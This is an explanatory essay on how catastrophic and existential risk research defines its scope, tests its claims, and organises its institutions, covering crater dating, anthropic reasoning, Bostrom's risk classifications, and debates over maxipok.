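# How Catastrophic Risk Research Organises Itself: Scope, Methods, Norms and Institutions

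## What catastrophic risk research is and why it struggles to test its claims

Catastrophic risk research studies global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk is one of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. An existential risk is one of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The field covers nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change and artificial intelligence. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, classes existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, though researchers disagree about where the thresholds lie.

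The field is young and small. In the Scopus database of academic publications, Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents up to 2024 for the term "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". Both counts are rough, because such searches pick up articles about "existential risks" to some industry and miss the many reports and online posts that are never published in journals.

### Counting craters

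A geologist can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting impact craters, dating them and dividing their number by the span of time they cover. The estimate answers an object-level question, meaning one about a particular danger. Whether the surviving craters are a fair sample of all impacts is a meta-level question, because it concerns the inquiry itself. The answer can change the estimate even if no one finds a new crater.

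The record of impacts on Earth is incomplete. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (Fernández, 2025) reports that known craters cluster on the old, stable parts of the continents, and that the structures geologists have studied represent only about 6% of the Earth's surface. Erosion and plate tectonics have erased the oldest craters. *Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering* (2011) uses a catalogue of 176 craters, of which only 14 are more than about 700 million years old. It therefore models the combined history of impacts and preservation, and does not claim to recover the history of impacts alone.

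Either erosion removed the missing craters or fewer asteroids struck in the distant past. Lunar craters can help distinguish between these explanations, because the same population of asteroids hits both the Earth and the Moon, and large lunar craters barely erode. Impacts throw up boulders, which tiny meteorites grind into soil over tens to hundreds of millions of years, so rockier craters are younger. As NASA explained, a heat sensor on a lunar orbiter can measure rockiness, since large rocks stay warm through the lunar night and fine soil does not. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, used this method to date lunar craters younger than a billion years and found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago. The Earth's craters showed a similar pattern, which suggested that the shortage of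 older ones reflects fewer impacts. The team also found little erosion of kimberlite pipes, the deep roots of extinct volcanoes, that formed in the same stable regions in the past 650 million years, so large craters of that age should have survived too.

If the impact rate did rise by that factor, anyone who estimates today's rate by averaging over the past billion years will get a little over half the true value.

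Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann objected in *Science* that erosion and an uncertain calibration of the lunar ages could explain the data with no change in the impact rate. Mazrouei (2019), replying for the original team, calculated that the critics' erosion figures would mean the stable regions had lost 30 to 40 km of rock in 650 million years, and that at most 0.2% of craters 20 to 30 km wide would last longer than 290 million years. Yet 5 of 16 known craters are between 290 and 650 million years old. With the critics' lunar calibration, the team's statistical test favoured a change in the impact rate by 6 to 1 using the lunar craters alone, and by 100 to 1 with the terrestrial craters added. The higher odds depend on the terrestrial crater record, whose completeness was in dispute, and the lunar craters alone give only moderate support.

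### Why ordinary feedback is missing

Claims about asteroid risk are comparatively easy to test. Researchers can compare the Earth's craters with those on another body, such as the Moon, and telescope surveys of nearby asteroids now provide more information about the present danger than craters do. Researchers have similar evidence for few other catastrophic risks.

Many of the catastrophes that researchers study have never happened. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, remarks that researchers do not have much to go on when a catastrophe would arise from new social or technological developments. Even a danger with a long history may leave almost no usable data. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite an estimate of 61% for the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, and add that we may never know what the odds really were. No nuclear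 war occurred in that period, but this single outcome is compatible with a risk of either 61% or 6%. Near misses would provide more evidence, but governments and armies do not always reveal them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use nuclear weapons and a fellow officer overruled him, but the incident remained largely unknown until 2002.

Long horizons also make claims hard to test. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Nobody can score that forecast before the next century, and even then survival would not prove it wrong, because it gave survival even odds. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, consider the figure "of little scientific or academic value", but grant that it drew attention to the subject.

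Then there is the possibility that the event removes the people who would have recorded it. Observers can find only those histories that left observers alive, which creates an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate it with a simple model. Let P be the chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Humanity comes through the period either because there was no eruption, with probability 1 − P, or because there was one and people survived it, with probability PQ. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is therefore

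PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

When P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the share is 1 in 11, or about 9%, although the true chance of an eruption was 50%. On this reasoning, survivors would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history provides no basis for confidence about events certain to kill everyone.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If deadly eruptions were common, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. This lowers the estimate by as much as the selection effect raises it. Once we know that k eruptions occurred, the chance that humanity survived them all is Q, the chance of surviving one, to the power k. This doesn't depend on P, the chance of an eruption, so survival adds no information about P. The observed frequency therefore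 remains a sound guide to P, much as the frequency of heads is a sound guide to a coin's unknown bias.

The main disagreement is over whether a person's own existence should count as ordinary evidence when it depended on the result. Thomas's case that it should seems stronger, but it requires a long record and a constant underlying rate, and the lunar craters cast doubt on a constant rate for asteroids. More crater evidence would not settle the philosophical part of the disagreement.

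### Criticism when tests are scarce

Catastrophic risk research cannot wait for outcomes to test its claims, so it depends heavily on how researchers divide their work and criticise one another. These are topics in social epistemology, the study of how groups and institutions gain, share and lose knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts Karl Popper's view that criticism serves to eliminate false theories with John Stuart Mill's view that it serves to improve them. Eliminating a theory requires a test that it can fail, so where such tests are rare, researchers have to rely more on criticism that improves theories.

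The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher analysed the division of cognitive labour in a 1990 article. An example with invented figures has ten researchers and two methods for attacking a problem. If all ten use the better method, they have an 80% chance of success. If only seven use it, their chance falls to 75%, but the other three have a 30% chance with the weaker method. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that somebody solves the problem is 1 − (0.25 × 0.70), or 82.5%. The group does better when a few members pursue an idea that everyone thinks is less promising. But a researcher who considers only which method is more likely to work will join the majority. Kitcher suggested that the desire for credit can correct this, because fewer people share the credit if the neglected method succeeds.

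That correction works best when somebody eventually succeeds and others can see it. In catastrophic risk research, few results show who was right, so credit comes mainly from colleagues and funders, who may prefer work on the method they already favour.

Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, asked what a community needs for criticism to be effective. Rolin (2021) lists the four norms from Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge*: publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority. Critics need somewhere to publish, and the people they criticise have to respond and sometimes change their minds. Both sides must share some standards for judging arguments. The equality is "tempered" because expertise still counts, but nobody may dismiss an objection merely because of who raised it. According to Science for the People's *The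 Deep Sociality of Science*, part of the reasoning is that people with different background assumptions are better placed to notice and revise them.

The crater dispute came fairly close to this pattern. *Science* printed the objection and the reply, the original team tried the rival calibration, and the argument was about erosion rates and statistical fits that both sides could check. It was a weak test of equality, since two of the critics had published the erosion estimate under discussion. Catastrophic risk research as a whole has more trouble providing venues for such exchanges. Sundaram and Mani know of few, if any, academic journals dedicated to it. They report that much of its output circulates as informal documents or as posts on sites such as the forum of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers, so outsiders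 who might object to a claim may never see it.

### From the atomic scientists to the research institutes

Scientific concern about human extinction grew out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and published the first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Beard and Bronson, the founders believed that public pressure would make politicians act responsibly. In 1947 the magazine put a "Doomsday Clock" on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others warned in a 1955 manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides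 of the Cold War, followed in 1957.

In the 1960s, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew attention to another danger, pesticides. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used the first global systems models to study population, pollution and resources. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They were challenging a long-standing view that mass extinctions were an illusion produced by gaps in the fossil record. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most scientists that global catastrophes had really happened. By then the astronomer Carl Sagan and others had warned that soot from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war and cause worldwide famine.

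The philosopher John Leslie treated extinction as a subject in its own right in *The End of the World* (1996). He defended the doomsday argument, which is based on the premise that each of us should reason as a random member of all the humans who will ever live. Up to 100 billion people have been born so far. A random person has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if 200 billion people will ever live, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if 100 trillion will. Leslie concluded that we underrate the chance of early extinction. Beard and Torres report that anthropic arguments like this one are widely accepted within the field, but that outsiders are generally sceptical.

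They date the field's beginning as a unified subject to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which grouped the separate dangers under the heading of existential risk. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press. The book's three main parts covered risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute opened in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2011 or 2012 (accounts differ) and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The Oxford institute has since closed.

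### Three waves

Beard and Torres sort the work since 2002 into three "waves" according to its definitions, values, classifications and methods. They do not claim that each wave replaced the one before or that the waves were separate social groups. Many researchers moved between them. Each wave also had to find evidence to use in place of observed outcomes.

The first wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Beard and Torres trace its values to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and to total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the sum of well-being in it. On the utilitarian view, if the future could hold vast numbers of flourishing people, losing it is far worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers. Its researchers traced causal chains from a trigger, such as an asteroid or a new technology, to extinction, and also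 relied on anthropic reasoning, which needs hardly any data.

Effective altruism shaped the second wave after 2009. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism and came to existential risk by asking where effort does the most good. Many adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They compared problems by how important, neglected and tractable each one is, and compared actions by expected value, which weights the value of each possible result by its probability. Because they treated probabilities as degrees of belief, they could assign a probability to an event that had never occurred. They based these estimates on surveys of experts, simple models and individual best guesses. The movement also brought in a lot of money and many new researchers.

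Beard and Torres describe a third wave of work that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. These researchers study the weaknesses of the societies a catastrophe strikes, not only the event that triggers it, arguing that a modest shock can bring down a fragile system. They hold a wider range of ethical views than the earlier waves, and most do not aim to maximise future value. Their approach gives them more to observe, since they can study supply chains, institutions and past collapses now, but it still cannot show how often such weaknesses would lead to extinction. Beard and Torres count themselves in this wave, which may bias their criticisms of the other two.

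Later work has changed Beard and Torres's numbering of the waves. Sundaram and Mani, citing a 2020 version of the same history, put Bostrom's papers in the second wave, together with effective altruism and longtermism. Beard and Torres's text starts the first wave with Bostrom and places the atomic scientists and their successors in a prehistory before it. The change merges two groups that Beard and Torres deliberately kept apart, one committed to transhumanism and the other not.

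## How the founding texts defined the scope of the field

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the field's central term by classifying risks by scope and intensity. Scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether a risk affects one person, a group or everybody. Intensity is either "endurable" or "terminal". Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks". A stolen car, by comparison, is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

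A terminal outcome can leave a person alive. Bostrom's examples for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence, which permanently rules out the kind of life that person wanted. Likewise, an existential risk is one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster from which humanity could recover does not qualify, however horrible. Bostrom therefore classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, and also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

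Bostrom's paper divides existential disasters into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. The other three classes are defined in terms of posthumanity, a condition in which people have used technology to go far beyond present human limits. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never reach that condition. In a "shriek", it reaches only a very narrow and undesirable form of it, for example because one selfish mind running on a computer takes over the world. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things we value. Readers who did not share Bostrom's hopes for posthumanity would have no obvious reason to class a crunch with extinction.

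Bostrom listed the "bangs", or sudden disasters that cause extinction, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off came third, above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. Bostrom reasoned that advanced civilisations might run so many simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated. He granted that this risk could look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument.

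Bostrom left supervolcanoes, solar flares, gamma-ray bursts and the loss of biodiversity off his list because he judged them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. His definition did not require him to exclude them. He had included nuclear war partly because nobody can be sure that it would not end humanity, and the same is true of a supervolcanic eruption.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can differ enormously. Sundaram and Mani report that a 2022 article, which Mani co-wrote, put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as 1 in 6. The philosopher Toby Ord had given 1 in 10,000. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and an eruption can threaten civilisation without permanently ruining its prospects.

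### A broader field in 2008

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, defined the scope more broadly and set only loose limits on what counts as serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. They would exclude an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, but include an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escaped unharmed. They left the range in between undefined and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

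Many such catastrophes have already happened. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The broader definition therefore gave researchers past cases to study, which existential risk by its nature cannot provide. It still included existential risks as an especially severe subset.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* covers volcanoes, pandemics, tyrannies and economic collapse in one book partly because many of the risks are causally linked. Large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and other particles into the atmosphere and alter the climate, so research on one bears on the others. Much of the harm from a pandemic or an act of nuclear terrorism would come from the breakdown of social order, so the study of social collapse is relevant to both.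 The risks also raise common questions of method, such as how people misjudge large risks.

They also had practical reasons for considering the risks together. Attention and money are limited, so somebody has to compare the dangers. People who look at one risk at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or support a precaution that reduces one risk but increases another. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which promoted the book and a July 2008 conference in Oxford, gave much the same reasons.

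The practical argument is stronger because it also applies to dangers that have no causal connection. Soot links asteroid impacts to nuclear war, for example, but links neither to a stable dictatorship. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) grouped documents from the resulting literature by how far their reference lists overlapped and found ten clusters. These clusters often drew on the same sources, with the largest overlaps between the field's foundational texts and its work on climate change and AI. Shared references show that researchers read the same texts, but not that they share methods. The team also found that many fields use the idea of global catastrophic risk only as a point for discussion.

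Bostrom and Ćirković also widened the field by refusing to confine the book to risks that suit rigorous methods, such as asteroid impacts, because that would leave out many of the largest. No such method gives the probability of a major biological attack in the next decade, for example. They included risks that may exist only because of our ignorance. Most experts believe that particle colliders cannot destroy the world, but anyone who is not certain of this still faces a risk in the subjective sense, just as an empty cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. The field's scope therefore depends on what people know, and a danger can drop out when they learn more.

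### Technological maturity replaces posthumanity

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), published in *Global Policy*, revised both the grid and the classes. Its new definition of existential risk covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The revised grid separates risks that affect many generations from those that affect all, or almost all, future generations. Only risks in the second group can be existential, and only if the harm is "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

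In the new classes, technological maturity took the place of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest that could feasibly be achieved. The classes are:

- Human extinction, which happens before humanity reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse and not recover, level off, or keep collapsing and recovering.
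- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and cannot be put right. One example is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The scheme has some unexpected results. Human extinction is not an existential catastrophe if it happens when the universe can no longer support life and humanity has already achieved much of what it could. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is not necessarily one either, because "humanity" here includes whatever our species might turn into.

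Bostrom conceded that the concept is partly evaluative. The criteria for extinction and stagnation are descriptive, but calling a future dismally flawed requires a view about what is valuable. He compared the concept to "democracy", a term that some cases clearly fit or fail to fit, while those in between require a value judgement. He also denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

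Counting stagnation as an existential risk also requires a value judgement. Stagnation itself may have a descriptive test, but it is existential only if falling short of technological maturity destroys the potential for *desirable* development. Bostrom argued that it plausibly would, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

### Lost potential or lost lives

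In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord kept the focus on potential, defining an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential" (quoted in Sundaram and Mani). He called the destruction itself an "existential catastrophe", which separates the event from the chance that it will happen. His wording is simpler than Bostrom's, but it does not specify what the potential consists of. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 definition is more concrete. It covers the elimination of humanity, or deaths on a scale that leaves the survivors unable to rebuild society to current living standards.

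Other researchers tried to define "global catastrophic risk" more precisely, mostly by setting a threshold for deaths. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation put it at 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people today, which is 82 times the 2008 figure. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a loss of 25% of the population combined with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They wanted a category for catastrophes without historical precedent, and suggested "global decimation" for losses of 10%.

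The choice of threshold changes which past events count as global catastrophes. By the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population. That is a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard but not by the 10% standard. Covid-19 meets the 2008 threshold for deaths if it killed 20 million people, as the upper estimates suggest, but not if it killed 7 million. The number of deaths needed to reach 10% also rises with population, and in 1918 it was about 185 million.

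In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh defined a global catastrophe without a numerical threshold, as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani find this more meaningful than a count of deaths, though they object that it does not address long-term effects. The definition is also harder to apply, because researchers would first have to agree on how much the system can absorb. A common definition of global catastrophic biological risks similarly refers to disasters that governments and the private sector together cannot control. Sundaram and Mani consider it biased towards sudden events, and researchers at Cambridge have asked whether transmissible chronic diseases might also qualify.

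### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a pandemic kills 10 million people. In the second, a war kills 99% of humanity, leaving about 82 million survivors whose descendants rebuild completely. In the third, a harsh world tyranny never ends but causes no mass deaths. In the fourth, people are contented, but technology stays at roughly today's level for as long as humanity lasts.

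| Definition | Pandemic | War, then recovery | Permanent tyranny | Contented standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (2002) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Global catastrophic risk (2008) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Existential risk (2012) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Existential risk (Ord, 2020) | No | No | Yes | Depends on what "potential" means |
| Existential risk (Future of Life Institute, 2015) | No | No | No | No |
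| Resilience exceeded (2014) | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No |
| At least 10% of people die (2016) | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least 25% die and critical systems fail (2022) | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the 2008 definition clearly includes the pandemic. The exclusion matters less in practice than it seems, because much of the research on limited catastrophes also applies to those that could end humanity. Bostrom noted in 2002 that disease monitoring, stockpiles of medicines and quarantine drills would help against both kinds of epidemic.

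The hardest case to accept is a war that kills 99% of people, which the existential definitions exclude only because the case stipulates a recovery. The definitions follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would remove all of the future. Nobody could be sure of a recovery beforehand, however. Bostrom pointed out that survivors might lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals their ancestors used. By 2012 Bostrom expected that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and wanted anyone who predicted otherwise to explain why. Because recovery is uncertain, research on it falls within the scope of existential risk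 even if most large wars do not.

Definitions based on death counts do not cover tyranny. For Bostrom, whether a tyranny is an existential risk depends on how long it lasts, and his 2012 grid places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential corner. His definitions therefore allow for research on surveillance and on what keeps regimes stable. Sundaram and Mani's working definitions restrict existential risk to extinction and irreversible collapse, and global catastrophic risk to less severe events from which collapse is recoverable. A permanent tyranny that keeps society running fits neither definition. Their wording also makes the two categories mutually exclusive, although the same review describes existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic ones.

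How the standstill is classified depends on the point of comparison. It would have counted as a crunch in 2002 and as a form of permanent stagnation in 2012, however happy the people were. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of existential risk includes a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life compared with what would otherwise have been possible, so the standstill qualifies if life could have become far better. Under the same book's definition, a global catastrophic risk must involve serious damage to well-being, and it is odd to say that contented people have suffered such damage. The claim that every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk therefore holds only if "damage" includes missing out on benefits that people never had.

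### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a practical rule from the concept and called it maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it in 2002 for moral action on behalf of humanity as a whole and defended it in more detail in 2012.

The 2012 argument depends on how many people could live in the future. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million people. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live or whether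 they exist yet, and not everyone in the field accepts those assumptions.

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, not "a principle of absolute validity", since preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral goal. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, so the worst case is always that humanity is about to end. Someone following maximin would therefore do whatever is best on that assumption, which in Bostrom's example means starting to party.

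The most detailed criticism of maxipok is *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi published through the research organisation Forethought in January 2026. They imagine a future in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. In this scenario, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

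If a future without the world government is worth 100 when humanity survives and 0 when it goes extinct, its expected value is 0.99 × 100, or 99. With the government, the value is 95. MacAskill and Assadi distinguish between the gain from a lower chance of catastrophe and any change in how good the surviving future is. Here the gain is 1 and the change is −5, so the world government does more harm than good. But a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe, so a strict follower of maxipok would count only the gain and support the government.

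The example works because the future can have intermediate levels of value. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for a strong version of the claim that futures divide this way, in which almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce one in between. If that were true, the only way to do much good would be to make the high-value futures more likely. They examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

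One possibility is convergence, in which any civilisation that is good enough eventually finds out what is best and pursues it. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them. People might also spend more on their ideals once great wealth has satisfied their own wants, but those ideals could be mistaken.

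Value might instead have a ceiling. A peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people seems close to the best possible future, and few would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. If many futures come close to the ceiling, survival is nearly all that matters. But MacAskill and Assadi find it implausible that badness also has a limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from neutral to terrible. If the terrible ones were bad enough, even a tiny chance of them could make human survival worse than extinction in expectation, contrary to maxipok.

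The last reason is that the best uses of resources may be far more valuable than almost any others. If so, the future of a civilisation that didn't pursue those uses would be almost worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Research on perception suggests the opposite, because sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus.

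They then argue that Dichotomy could be false even if the best uses of space are vastly better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently, so the total value could be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. They add that someone who is unsure whether futures are dichotomous should not expect them to be, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a smoother one puts more probability on the values between the peaks.

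MacAskill and Assadi think that some changes this century, even those short of a catastrophe, could last indefinitely. They therefore reject another defence of maxipok, that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Advanced AI might enforce a constitution forever, for example, and settlers might be able to defend distant star systems against much stronger attackers. They think such changes are at least as likely as extinction this century. Instead of maxipok, they propose focusing on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

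Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised several objections. One commenter argued that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might adopt. *Against Maxipok*, the commenter said, had not shown that pursuing grand challenges would do better. The same commenter thought that a weaker version of Dichotomy might be enough. If most of the bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave the future less than 10% as good, they are already existential catastrophes and maxipok covers them. Another reader questioned the argument about divided space, arguing that the good and bad choices of a vast number of independent groups would average out, and that the average would be hard to influence. A third argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not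 to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

The world-government case shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer. Bostrom had already allowed for exceptions, so the case counts mainly against people who treat the rule as their only goal. How often the rule misleads depends largely on how large a loss counts as "drastic". If only losses of 90% or more are drastic, a regime certain to halve the value of the future is not an existential catastrophe, although by the paper's arithmetic it is as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. A lower threshold would make the rule cover that regime, but it would also require finer judgements about which futures are better, and maxipok became easy to agree on because it avoided such judgements. The problem would be rare if the weaker Dichotomy were true, but the commenter offered the Dichotomy as an intuition,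 without evidence.

### What to call the field

The word "existential" is also understood in different ways. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, another post on the forum, objects that the word suggests a threat to humanity's existence but not a loss of its potential. Some specialists use it in the narrower sense. In *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that existential risk also includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but applies the term only to scenarios related to extinction. In other fields, the term can mean something else. When Jehn and colleagues searched a database for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", they had to discard whole clusters of irrelevant documents, including some about the risk illness poses to patients.

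One remedy would be to call the whole field "global catastrophic risk". Jehn and colleagues found that hardly anyone outside the field uses that term, which makes it easy to search for, and they used only that term in their title. US legislators also know the term, having passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The Act refers to consequences such as the destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilisation, and its examples include supervolcanoes, which Bostrom had left out twenty years earlier. Researchers can work on a global catastrophic risk without holding any view about posthumanity or the value of people who do not yet exist.

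The broader name, "global catastrophic risk", could draw attention away from permanent losses. Bostrom warned in 2012 that new research money might go to global catastrophic risks "that involve little or no existential risk", or to minor dangers that established disciplines already know how to study. In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković had chosen the broader subject as a foundation for thinking about large risks in general, and hoped it would encourage serious work on existential ones.

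On balance, the broader name seems better for the field, as long as researchers keep separate terms for extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent tyranny. It would need to keep its loose 2008 meaning, though, because if the definition required the deaths of 10% or 25% of the population, a permanent tyranny would fall outside the field unless it also killed hundreds of millions of people.

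## Why research and capacity were ranked ahead of action on single risks

Maxipok sets the goal of lowering the chance of existential catastrophe but does not specify how to pursue it. Bostrom recommended several measures against particular dangers, but came to think that money might do more good if it first went to research and the capacity to use the results.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), written for general readers, gives the shortest version of the argument. Existential risks had barely been studied, so little was known about how large they were, how they affected one another or which measures would reduce them most cost-effectively. The obvious measures would help only a little, and much better ones could probably be found. Bostrom therefore called research on the risks and on countermeasures "a strong candidate" for the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk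 at the time. He thought that building the capacity to act on that research later could also be extremely cost-effective, for example by funding researchers, supporting organisations that raise money for the field and making the subject better known.

The conclusion needs two more premises, which Bostrom left unstated. Research has to be cheap compared with the spending it guides, and the people who control that spending have to take notice of it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill state the second premise in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that even if no known measure for the far future beats the best ways of helping people now, research that might find such a measure could easily beat them, provided that later governments or philanthropists take notice of the results.

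Bostrom also supported some direct action. In 2002 he recommended a public watchdog to commission advance reviews of hazardous physics experiments, and more money for mapping asteroids. He listed these alongside a call for research, without ranking them by cost-effectiveness. His examples of direct action in the FAQ are asteroid mapping and an underground refuge. The refuge would hold a quarantined staff and supplies for a decade or more, so that a small population could survive a plague, a nuclear winter or an unforeseen disaster. He thought asteroid mapping would reduce existential risk only by a tiny amount, but might still do more good than conventional philanthropy.

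Asteroid mapping, the field's standard example of a direct measure, is also a form of research, because it is a cheap way to find out whether expensive deflection is needed. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* reports that by 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least 1 km across. Most of the expected cost of asteroid defence is for detection, because nobody pays to deflect an asteroid until a survey finds one on a collision course.

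### Fewer papers than the dung beetle

Bostrom insisted in 2002 that existential risk needed more research, while admitting that researchers always conclude this about their field. Scholars, Bostrom wrote, had produced more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. A decade later, Bostrom charted how many papers in the Scopus database matched "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction" in August 2012, to show that academics paid strikingly little attention to human extinction compared with less important topics.

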